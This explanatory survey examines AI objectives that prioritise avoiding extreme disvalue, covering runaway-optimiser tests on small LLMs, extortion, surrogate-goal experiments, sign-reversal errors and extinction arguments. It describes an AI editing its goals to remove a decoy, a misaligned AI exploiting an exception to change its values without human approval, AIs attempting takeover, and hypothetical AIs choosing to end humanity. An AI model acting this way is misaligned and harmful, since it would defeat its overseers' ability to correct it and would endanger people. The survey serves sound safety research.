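Writing down a bounded objective doesn't ensure that a trained model will follow it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested this with simple text games lasting 100 steps. In one, the model had to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity near a target of 100. It earned one point for each unit it consumed, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference. Another game had two independent quantities of this kind. In another, the model could divide up to 10 units a step between two totals, with diminishing rewards for each and a penalty for imbalance. The model always saw the separate rewards and the full history.

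Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each game ten times with Claude 3.5 Haiku and ten times with GPT-4o mini, two small models. Both models usually managed a single quantity well. With two quantities, they often began correctly but then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities under control for about 40 steps, then went on consuming until one was 227 units above its target. In another, it increased its consumption by 5 units at almost every step, until it was consuming 325 units per step. By then the quantity was nearly 11,000 units too high, and the model was earning 325 points a step and losing about 110,000.

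The game with diminishing returns produced a similar failure. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku was giving all 10 units to the same total by the eleventh step, and it finished with 1,076 in one total and 154 in the other. An explicit instruction to balance the totals improved the results but did not prevent every failure. In one run with this instruction, GPT-4o mini began with an even split but was giving everything to one total by the sixth step. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover from such a pattern, though some runs succeeded to the end.

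These failures resemble the pursuit of an unbounded goal, but they may have a simpler cause. One hypothesis from Pihlakas and Kuriakose is that language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so a model that has consumed a little more on several turns may repeat the increase without pursuing any goal. Another is that developers train models on plain sums of separate rewards, which make it acceptable to neglect one goal. They suggest training with concave functions instead but have not tested whether this would help. Neither hypothesis fully explains why the models coped with one quantity and failed with two independent ones.

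The evidence is also narrow. Pihlakas and Kuriakose aimed to illustrate types of failure and give no overall failure rates, and newer models might do better. Still, both models had clear instructions, visible penalties and an easy task, and in some runs they drifted only after many correct steps. A short test would have missed those failures. In the game with a limit of 10 units a step, the models rarely if ever tried to exceed the limit, and the software rejected any attempt. A designer who needs a bound to hold over a long period would do better to enforce it outside the model as well.

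## Threats, extortion and errors that reverse the objective

Anyone who knows that an AI puts avoiding extreme disvalue first can tell what to threaten it with. Extortion means threatening to cause something the target disvalues in order to gain a concession. Yudkowsky warns in Arbital that if an AI holds a full account of human values and isn't immune to extortion, the worst outcome by those values becomes the most effective threat against it, which could make that outcome more likely. The AI loses resources by giving in, but refusing may be far worse because the threatener may carry out the threat.

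### How much each objective would concede

Suppose an AI has secured a flourishing future worth 1,000, and someone demands part of it. If the AI refuses, the probability of a separate disaster of size D rises by p. An AI that maximises plain expected value will concede up to p × D. If D is 100,000 and p is one in 2,000, it will concede up to 50.

| Objective | Most the AI would concede | In the example |
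|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | p × D | 50 |
| Disvalue weight of 10 | k × p × D | 500 |
| Ceiling only | goods whose capped value equals p × D | about 931 |
| Tail average, worst 0.1% | (p / 0.001) × D, up to D | all 1,000 |
| Maximin | up to D | all 1,000 |
| Lexical priority | any lower good | all 1,000 |
| Floor at −B, with B at 10,000 | p × B | 5 |

The ceiling does surprisingly badly because, although it makes the AI refuse risky bets for a large gain, it also makes the AI put little weight on keeping most of that gain. In the example, the first 69 units of value count for almost as much as the other 931, so the AI gives up the 931 to remove a modest risk.

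A disvalue weight raises the limit on what the AI will concede only when the AI gives up goods above the baseline. If the threatener demands that the AI cause ordinary suffering, the weight multiplies both the suffering demanded and the harm threatened, so the AI will cause at most 50 units of suffering. A lexical AI would cause any amount of ordinary suffering, as long as none of it counted as extreme. A maximin AI has no reason to comply if the threatener might carry out the threat anyway, because complying and refusing then have the same worst outcome.

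A threatener can demand more by threatening something worse, unless the AI's objective has a floor. If the floor is at −B, threatening harm beyond −B gains the threatener nothing, so a threatener who wants more has to make the threat more credible instead. This may also limit the damage if the threat is carried out. However, the floor limits only what the AI gives up for each threat, so if the threatener comes back every week, the AI may give up p × B every week.

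*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* says that extortion still lacks a rigorous definition. An extortionist typically threatens to do something that would be pointless except to put pressure on the target. But a supplier that says it will stop deliveries unless the price goes up may be making a threat or merely refusing a bad deal. An AI without a rigorous definition may give in to extortion or refuse useful trades.

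### Threats that are almost certainly empty

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by Yudkowsky that Nick Bostrom developed further, a stranger claims to have fantastic powers and demands money. In one version, the stranger threatens to use these powers to harm an astronomical number of people unless the target pays. The claim is almost certainly false, but the harm is so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to outweigh the money.

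Suppose the stranger threatens 10³⁰ units of disvalue and the AI puts the chance that the threat is real at one in 10²⁰. An AI that maximises plain expected value would accept a loss of up to ten billion units to avert the threat. With a floor at −10,000, it would accept a loss of at most 10⁻¹⁶ units. An AI with no floor can still resist larger and larger claims if its scepticism grows as fast as the claims do. If it assigns a tenth of the probability whenever the threatened harm is ten times larger, the expected harm, p × D, stays the same, and the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating.

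Even a lexical AI would pay the stranger only if paying lowered the overall chance of extreme disvalue. Paying might not do so, because the money could help the stranger or an imitator cause extreme disvalue. As with any lexical choice between tiny risks, errors in the AI's estimates would largely determine its choice.

A real extortionist has some means of causing the harm and usually loses something by causing it. The AI can investigate both, and it can make threats less attractive by refusing to give in. A mugger, by contrast, only has to claim a larger harm. Ignoring very small probabilities therefore helps against muggers, although the ignored risks add up. It does not help against a credible threat with a one-in-2,000 chance.

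### Choices that lead to a sure loss

Someone can also exploit an AI without threatening it if its choices are inconsistent. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, minus the payments. Philosophers call this a money pump.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson builds money pumps for less obvious inconsistencies, including violations of independence, the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third one shouldn't change which is better. Tail averages violate this condition. An AI that judges plans by their worst 8 percent of cases prefers Plan C, which averages about 9 in those cases, to Plan A, which averages about −388. The same AI then faces a coin toss in which tails brings a certain +1,000 and heads leads to Plan A, but after heads someone will offer to swap A for C.

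The AI knows it would accept the swap. But before the toss, the worst 8 percent of all cases are roughly the worst 16 percent of the cases after heads, and at 16 percent A looks better than C. Those cases average about 306 if the AI will keep A and 9 if it will swap. So it pays 50 units in advance to cancel the offer, even though it could have kept A without paying by turning the offer down.

Rank-dependent rules can also violate independence, and so can maxmin expected utility, which judges each plan by the least favourable of several probability models. Gustafsson discusses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. For a $100 prize, the lowest expected winnings are about $33 from betting on red and nothing from betting on black, so an AI using this rule prefers red. Adding yellow to both bets reverses its preference, because the lowest expected winnings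 are then about $67 from "black or yellow" and $33 from "red or yellow". An exploiter can get an agent with these preferences to pay for a gamble that is worse than its original one, whichever ball comes up.

Disvalue weights and bounded utility functions don't have this weakness, since the AI still maximises the expected value of a single number. Lexical priority doesn't have it either, because it violates only continuity, for which Gustafsson claims just "almost a money-pump argument". If an agent will always pay a fixed sum to remove a risk, however small, an exploiter can collect the sum and almost certainly never have to provide anything in return. This is not a sure loss, because the agent's risk does fall. Gustafsson grants that a rule against such payments may be less compelling than a rule against sure losses. The difference matters little to a designer, because a lexical AI would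 still spend everything it has on ever smaller reductions in risk.

Gustafsson rejects the common reply that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. He thinks that if the agent still prefers to deviate when the time comes, it would be irrational not to, and that if it has to change its preferences to avoid exploitation, the original ones were flawed. He also argues that the ability to bind oneself is an extra option, which the agent may not have or may find too burdensome. These are good arguments about what rationality requires, but they matter less to a designer who can build that ability into the AI before anyone makes it an offer. Money pumps are also less dangerous than extortion, because the exploiter takes ordinary goods and doesn't need to cause a disaster.

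### Refusing as a policy

Extortionists have little reason to threaten an AI that never gives in. Suppose a threatener would gain 500 units if the AI gave in and lose 10 by carrying out the threat if it refused. Making the threat is worthwhile if the AI gives in more than about 2 percent of the time, so the AI has to refuse almost always and convince the threatener that it will. Someone who is bluffing would not lose those 10 units and may try anyway.

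The AI must also keep to a policy of refusing threats when its own objective favours giving in. A lexical AI would adopt this policy only if it reduced extreme disvalue overall. Suppose an AI that gives in attracts 100 threats, and one in a thousand leads to disaster by accident. The expected number of disasters is then 0.1. If refusing reduced the number of threats to two, but threateners carried out one in ten of those, the expected number would be 0.2, so refusing would be worse despite preventing 98 threats.

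Other agents can make firm commitments too. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If each must act before it can check what the other has done, both demands may become irrevocable, and nothing then prevents a conflict. Making the demands conditional might not help, because an AI that promises to back down when it meets an incompatible demand gives others a reason to make one.

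Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that threateners might punish an agent for adopting a policy that makes threats less profitable. They would target whatever the agent cares about most. He doesn't consider this a decisive objection, but if an AI cares most about preventing severe suffering, the punishment would be the kind of disaster its designer wanted to avoid.

### Giving threateners a harmless target

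Baumann proposes a surrogate goal, which makes an agent disvalue something harmless so that people threaten to bring that about instead of threatening what matters. In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her goals to include a strong desire that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across should exist. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a harmless sphere.

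The details are hard to get right. The sphere has to be rare, or Alice will waste effort preventing ordinary ones. Baumann suggests that she could disvalue spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat. Her concern should also grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a larger one instead of adding a death threat. Threatening the sphere should be about as attractive to him as threatening her life was. If it is less attractive, he will go back to death threats, and if it is much more so, she will face more threats.

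Private information makes this balance harder to find. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example that Bob may know spheres are expensive for him to make, while Alice does not. She can allow for this possibility by making the sphere a more tempting target, but that weakens her bargaining position. People also judge what others value by what they do. An agent that puts no resources into its surrogate goal except under threat gives no sign of caring about it, while one that puts in a lot is wasting them. Baumann hopes that developers could instead make an AI's goals open to inspection.

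An asymmetric objective makes it even more important to limit the surrogate goal to threats. For a lexical AI to take spheres as seriously as extreme disvalue, it would have to give both the same top priority. If it did so outside threats as well, it would sacrifice any amount of ordinary good to remove a tiny chance of a sphere, and it might accept real torment to prevent a large enough one. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a narrower method that requires no general change in what the AI values. The AI only has to be about as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against its real goal, when carrying out either would be about equally burdensome for the threatener.

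### Agreements that make conflict less harmful

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. If both commissions send an army to enforce a demand, the countries go to war.

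The countries can agree to instruct their commissions to send only a leader, with no army, and to treat a clash between two leaders as if it were as bad as war. Each commission then faces the same choice as before, with the same rewards and penalties, so if it would have demanded the desert originally, it should still demand it. But if both demand it, nobody fights. The countries don't have to predict what their commissions will do or agree on a fair division, but they have to assume that the commissions treat two situations with the same structure alike, and each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's.

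Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Their example is a version of Chicken in which two players choose to dare or swerve, and each loses 9 if both dare. The players agree to play with tokens instead, and the result decides what they do and who pays whom. The agreement changes each payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3 and the top payoff of 5 stays the same. The players face the same strategic choices, but no result is worse than before.

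In randomly generated games, such payments made improvements considerably more common and larger. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that if players can sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result, improvements exist in almost any game that isn't a contest over a fixed total. But an improvement may still leave a terrible outcome possible. For the near miss at −100,000, the formula for Chicken gives about −50,000.

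Other proposals take effect only when bargaining fails. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each agent uses a program that bargains as usual but offers to replace a conflict with something better for both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands half of the influence, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With these programs, they make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each tries to take over without the device. This avoids the worst outcome, though people might still suffer badly in the struggle.

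Agents won't necessarily accept such an agreement. If conflict becomes less harmful, one side may demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. The other side would then do better to refuse, unless it could check that the agreement had not raised the demands. The two sides might also prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which could help when nobody can inspect an AI's program beforehand.

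Ordinary safety rules might also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that if a war between AIs had killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve the change. It suggests an exception for this case, but a misaligned AI could use the exception as an excuse to change its values, so developers would have to define it very narrowly.

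### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, report what they describe as the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will spend money spreading damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the first.

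In the simplest method, the researchers explained surrogate goals in the prompt and told the model to adopt one. In another, they used three separate prompts. The model first classified whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

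Fine-tuning and the three-step method matched the original behaviour much more closely than the simple prompt did. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios, where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by more than 10 when the models answered without reasoning first. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

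Before the main experiment, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as readily as to real ones. Other models seemed inclined never to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour, so the results don't show how the models would respond to threats without them.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may behave differently. The test was also easier than real extortion would be. Each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse. No threatener adapted to the model's policy or had to decide whether to believe it. Because the models gave equal weight to both threats, a threatener would have no reason to choose the harmless one. The researchers suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats, but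 they did not test this.

### When the objective changes sign

A programming mistake or a corrupted bit could make an AI pursue the opposite of its objective. The asymmetry, which had made the AI cautious, would then make it more dangerous. An AI with a disvalue weight of ten would value each unit of disvalue ten times as much as each lost unit of good. A lexical AI would put causing extreme disvalue before everything else.

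The effect of reversing a bounded utility function depends on which end has the limit. If the original has a ceiling and no floor, the reversed version has a floor and no ceiling, so the AI's score can rise without limit as disvalue increases. Reversing the ceiling-only function used for the four plans would give extinction a score of +10, the near miss +1,000 and a disaster ten times worse +10,000. The AI would then prefer a 2 percent chance of the near miss to certain extinction.

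With both limits, the reversed scores are about 0.909 for extinction, 0.999 for the near miss and 0.9999 for the larger disaster. The AI would now prefer certain extinction even to a 90 percent chance of the near miss, and it would have little reason to make a disaster worse. A floor therefore helps against reversal as well as extortion, although it makes a properly working AI negatively timid. The reversed AI is still unsafe, because it will choose the near miss over extinction if it can reliably cause one.

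A mistake might also reverse only part of the objective. If a lexical AI compares extreme disvalue correctly but reverses the sign of everything else, its choices hardly change, because the second number matters only when two plans tie exactly on the first. If the mistake reverses the first number instead, the AI will choose Plan A from the four plans because A is the most likely to end in a near miss.

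Yudkowsky argues in Arbital that an AI with an exact description of human values, V, is very close in design to one that pursues −V. People don't usually worry that a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close in design to one that gives −34; they just try to prevent the error. He thinks designers may have to treat extinction the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. But fates worse than extinction are a much narrower range of outcomes, so he thinks designers can keep well away from them. An objective that carefully ranks the worst outcomes brings the design closer to them, because it would give a reversed AI a precise description of what to pursue.

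### A decoy, and why the AI might delete it

One apparent solution is to add a meaningless worst outcome to the objective:

U = V + W

The term W in the AI's utility function U makes the worst possible event a piece of paper with a particular number on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to produce the paper, so the decoy W works as a surrogate goal.

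This works against reversal only if a reversed AI gains more from printing each sheet of paper than from any suffering it could cause with the same resources. If only the first sheet counted, the AI would print it and then use everything else to minimise V. If V has no lower bound, the designer may not be able to guarantee that each sheet counts for enough.

Yudkowsky thinks the AI would remove the decoy anyway, because nobody would write that number on paper if the AI didn't disvalue it. Suppose the paper counts as −200,000 and having W creates a one-in-a-million chance that someone will produce it. By building a successor without W, the AI removes an expected disvalue of 0.2, which may be enough to justify the change. He also considers choosing an event that would occasionally happen even without W, so that the AI couldn't prevent it by deleting W. But the designer would then have to set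 the weight low enough that the AI didn't neglect V to prevent the event, which conflicts with making it the worst outcome of all.

Baumann doesn't think this problem is insurmountable. The AI could care about keeping its modified goals, or it could follow a decision theory that chooses the best overall policy in advance, which could include taking threats against the decoy seriously. He admits that it is unclear how to make an AI commit to never changing its goals, and that such a commitment might prevent useful changes. His replies are more convincing for extortion than for reversal, because a policy of responding to threats can help an AI whose objective is intact but gives no protection once a fault has replaced that objective with its opposite.

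Stuart Armstrong offered a different answer when Robert Miles asked whether any utility function could have good results whether an AI maximised or minimised it. He suggested picking two excellent outcomes, scoring one +1 and the other −1, and giving everything else zero. Under certain assumptions about which combinations of outcomes are possible, the AI aims for something excellent whichever sign its objective has. But extinction and the near miss both score zero, the same as an ordinary day, so the AI would choose a 51 percent chance of its favourite outcome with a 49 percent chance of the near miss over a 50 percent chance of that outcome with no danger.

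### One label for death and everything worse

Yudkowsky prefers to solve this by not giving an early AI a complete account of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. The AI would perform limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people would label death and everything worse simply as "bad". A reversed AI might then kill everyone, but its objective would give it no reason to do anything worse.

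This in effect sets a floor at the level of extinction. It also helps against extortion, because an extortionist gains no more by threatening torment than by threatening death. Yudkowsky warns that some errors might still lead the AI to the distinctions its makers left out. A reader's comment on the entry raises the more basic doubt that, because people's values are mostly comparisons, learning what they like may reveal just as much about what they dislike.

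The single label doesn't necessarily make the AI reckless or willing to end civilisation. If extinction and the near miss both count as −1,000, Plan A has the highest expected value, at 988. But an AI that gives lexical priority to avoiding anything "bad" picks Plan C, which has the lowest chance of a bad outcome among the four plans, and ranks Plan S last.

The drawback appears when the AI has to choose between bad outcomes. Given a choice between a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 9 percent chance of the near miss, it picks the near miss. If the probabilities are equal, it has no preference. Another commenter makes this objection and adds that such an AI would also refuse a severely ill person who begged to die. To give priority to preventing the worst outcomes, an objective must distinguish them from extinction, but it then contains what an AI with the objective reversed would need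 to seek them out.

Which danger is greater depends on how likely each failure is. Suppose an AI that ranks the worst outcomes has a one-in-a-million chance of a sign error that leads to a near miss. An AI with the single label has a one-in-100,000 chance of having to choose between extinction and a near miss, and it picks the near miss half the time. The AI with the single label is then five times as likely to cause a near miss. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be one-twentieth as likely to cause one. Nobody has good estimates of either probability.

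A designer could leave it to people to distinguish the worst outcomes from other bad ones. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI notice possible bad consequences short of death and describe them to its operators. The AI could also stop and ask whenever every available plan was labeled "bad". Its objective would not have to specify which outcomes were worst, because the operators would know, but this works only while people can still answer.

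## Conflict with values that favour large-scale flourishing

An AI that avoids extreme disvalue by settling for modest improvements gives up whatever a larger civilisation could have achieved. People with expansionist values, who think a flourishing civilisation gets better without limit as it grows, regard that as an enormous loss.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. He estimates that a computer built from the resources of one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Every century of delay in settling the supercluster then loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological humans are possible, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten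 trillion lives a second. Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide decent conditions. In a near miss, the civilisation has that ability but its AI misuses it.

Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed, although these figures seem to imply that people should develop technology as fast as they can. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, while a catastrophe could waste all of it. By his estimate, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

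An expansionist can therefore tolerate a slow AI. An AI that takes an extra million years to start on a billion-year future gives up 0.1 percent of that future. But if it chooses Plan C and never goes further, it gets 10 units instead of 1,000. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential, so that outcome could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

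In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which people survive deserves about as much priority as survival. The essay opens a series, written partly with Fin Moorhouse, that relies on the idea that humanity is closer to the maximum on survival than on flourishing. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* examines this idea. In one model, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a future's value as the product of many factors, each between zero and one. If there are ten factors and each is one half, the future achieves about a thousandth of the best possible value.

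*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures of negative value. The model is also difficult to extend to near misses. If nine factors are perfect and the tenth is −1, the product is as bad as the best future is good, which fits the idea of a near miss. But if two factors are −1, the product is positive again.

A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren. Today's world with all its harms removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of the maximum. Plan C could therefore lead to a world that is very good by ordinary standards, even though an expansionist would count it as an almost total loss.

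### The price of each form

In the worked example, an AI that chooses Plan C over Plan A gives up about 879 units of expected value. The loss may be far greater if the flourishing future is worth more than 1,000. The table compares several objectives with that future valued at 1,000 and at one billion, and everything else unchanged.

| Objective | Expected value given up, flourishing worth 1,000 | Expected value given up, flourishing worth one billion |
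|---|---|---|
| Disvalue weight of 10 | 879 (chooses C) | 0 (chooses A) |
| Ceiling only | 879 (chooses C) | about 989 million (chooses C) |
| Tail average, worst 0.1% | 879 (chooses C) | about 989 million (chooses C) |
| Lexical priority or maximin | 1,889 (chooses S) | about 989 million (chooses S) |
| Ceiling and floor | 0 (chooses A) | 0 (chooses A) |

An AI with a finite disvalue weight k rejects an ambitious plan only while the plan's extra upside is less than k times its extra expected disvalue. The most it can give up by choosing the cautious plan is therefore

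(k − 1) × extra expected disvalue

For Plans A and C with k at 10, this is about 899 units, however large the flourishing future is. For this reason, an expansionist who has to accept some asymmetry should prefer a finite weight. A large enough upside can override the weight, which makes it a poor safeguard but also limits the value lost by using it.

The loss from Plan S is probably too small in the table. In the example, painless extinction has a value of −1,000, but an expansionist would also count everything that people might have achieved later without the AI's help. If people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of eventually reaching a future worth one billion units, extinction would mean an expected loss of one million units.

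### The world-destruction objection

Under the strongest form of negative utilitarianism, people's only duty is to minimise suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that anyone able to kill all sentient beings painlessly would then have a duty to do so. Ingemar Hedenius had made the same argument in Swedish three years earlier, against his own moral theory. The duty would apply even in a paradise, if anyone there would ever again feel a mild pain. An AI with lexical priority for preventing severe suffering would spare that paradise, but it would not spare the present world, because Plan S is the only one of the four plans that removes every chance of severe suffering.

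Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, faces an objection at least as strong. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more wellbeing in total. Under traditional utilitarianism this would be right, even if the victims live in a paradise without suffering. It can also be right when the new beings suffer more than the people they replace, if their extra happiness outweighs the extra suffering, whereas negative utilitarianism forbids that replacement.

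Knutsson finds killing for the sake of extra happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering. Many people approve when a police officer shoots someone about to commit murder, or when an owner puts down a badly injured animal, but creating happier beings does not seem to him a good enough reason to kill. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written favourably about humanity stepping down in favour of "blissful" robots, though Knutsson thinks he may have a gradual and peaceful replacement in mind.

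Knutsson's reply affects the choice of an AI's objective because an AI with traditional utilitarian goals might also kill everyone. It could use people as raw material, or remove them in case they interfered with its plans. An expansionist who rejects a suffering-focused AI because it might choose Plan S must therefore address this danger before accepting a happiness-maximising AI. But Knutsson compares two theories, and the objections to both may be sound. A designer who finds both convincing has a reason to restrict killing under either objective.

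Other replies concern what would happen in practice. An attempt to kill everyone might leave wild animals to suffer, or sentient life might evolve again. If humanity survived, it might one day reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. Knutsson also points out that people with unusual values do better by compromising with others than by fighting them.

Such practical obstacles may not stop a very powerful AI. Without anyone's help, it could wipe out wild animals too and keep watch so that life did not return. Its designers, however, depend on investors, staff and governments, hardly any of whom would tolerate an AI that might choose Plan S. Even a designer who cared only about suffering would therefore have a strong reason to exclude that plan.

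Knutsson describes another argument that depends less on the AI's power. On some theories of rational choice, an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what similar agents decide. If an AI overrides everyone else's values and destroys their world, it should raise its estimate of how often similar AIs elsewhere do things that are terrible by its own values. In a large enough universe, the expected harm from those AIs might outweigh the suffering the first AI prevents. An AI that considers only the effects it causes would ignore this argument.

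Plan S would also violate the values of most people who think humanity's absence would be good. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "further-loss" views, which include expansionist ones, the state is bad because of everything it prevents. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only if the process involves suffering or early death. "Pro-extinctionists" think the state would be better than continued existence, but most of them still object to suffering and involuntary death, and Plan S would cut every life short without consent.

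Some suffering-focused writers build such an objection into their theories. Knutsson combines a focus on reducing severe suffering with a requirement to behave well. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) tries to avoid the duty to end all life by basing value on needs, including the need not to suffer, instead of on pleasure and pain. If people also need to go on living, Plan S would frustrate that need, but the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give it against severe suffering.

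### How a little moral doubt changes the choice

A designer who finds negative utilitarianism convincing might still admit a small chance that happiness and survival matter too. Suppose the designer assigns a 95 percent probability to the view that only suffering counts and 5 percent to plain expected value, and the AI maximises the weighted average. The AI then chooses Plan C, which scores 0.4, over A and S, which both score about −50. C would still narrowly beat S if the designer gave plain expected value only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct.

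If p is the probability of the view that counts everything, G a plan's expected upside and D its expected suffering, the average for Plans A, C and N is

pG − D

This gives the same ranking as a disvalue weight of 1/p, so a p of 5% is equivalent to a weight of 20. Moral doubt therefore turns an objective that ignores happiness into one that counts happiness but gives suffering more weight, and that also counts the lives lost in Plan S.

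The average has the same weakness as a finite weight, because the view that assigns the largest stakes can dominate it. If the flourishing future is worth one billion, a 5 percent chance that it matters is enough to make the AI choose Plan A. An expansionist may welcome this result, but someone worried about near misses will not. The calculation also assumes that both views measure value in the same units. A lexical view cannot be included in the average, because no finite number can represent its top priority.

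### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

People who count happiness and suffering equally may also end up favouring extinction if they are cautious about risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, directs this argument at longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and make it better. His simple model contains four possible futures:

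| Future | Value | Probability now |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give money to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through painless means. The probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. On plain expected value, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion years of extremely happy human life.

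Pettigrew then applies Buchak's rank-dependent rule, which gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. The risk function is p¹·⁵, which represents moderate caution. Someone with this attitude would value a guarantee of seeing 35 new bird species about as much as an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

Under plain expected value, the happy future adds 10¹⁴ to the total and the miserable one subtracts 10¹². The risk function reduces the first figure to about 3 × 10¹¹ and raises the second to about 1.5 × 10¹². Making a long future more likely then does more harm than good, so the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation. With these numbers, the recommendation switches at an exponent of about 1.4.

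An AI with the same risk function would still choose Plan A from the four plans, by about 834 to 10. The function reduces the weight of unlikely gains the most, and Plan A very probably leads to a flourishing future, while Pettigrew gives his happy future only one chance in 100,000. If the miserable future stays a hundred times less likely than the happy one, an exponent of 1.5 favours extinction only when the happy future's probability is below about one in 10,000. A more optimistic longtermist can therefore be moderately risk-averse without wanting to hasten extinction.

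Pettigrew finds that the result hardly depends on the current probability of extinction. If art, science and similar achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 prefers the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, even an eightfold increase in value is not enough. The result can also reverse if the donations improve the odds of good futures relative to miserable ones, but the improvement must be much larger for very risk-averse donors.

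He also argues that the conclusion may apply to donors who are not risk-averse. He imagines a leader roped to a group of hikers, some of whom would refuse a dangerous climb. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back even if most would go on, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He reasons that most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so decisions about their future should be cautious. Pettigrew says he doesn't know whether to accept the conclusion or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

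Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject the argument about other people's attitudes. They think a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent would explain the intuition about the hikers more naturally, though they don't claim that this duty exists. Such a duty would also allow a doctor to perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's attitude to risk.

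Future people raise a further difficulty because present choices affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone choosing between having a child now and having a different child later. The first child would face an even chance of great happiness or misery and grow up cautious. The second would be moderately happy and grow up loving risk. Either choice turns out to be wrong by the resulting child's attitude to risk, since the cautious attitude favours having waited and the risk-loving one favours having taken the gamble. An AI that shaped a whole population would face this problem on a much larger scale, and it could also influence the attitudes it was supposed to respect.

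They also argue that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of a happy or mediocre future than the chance of extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Extinction is also unlikely to be peaceful, since a voluntary movement would need everyone to stop having children. War, deliberate climate change or a dangerous AI could leave survivors in a worse world.

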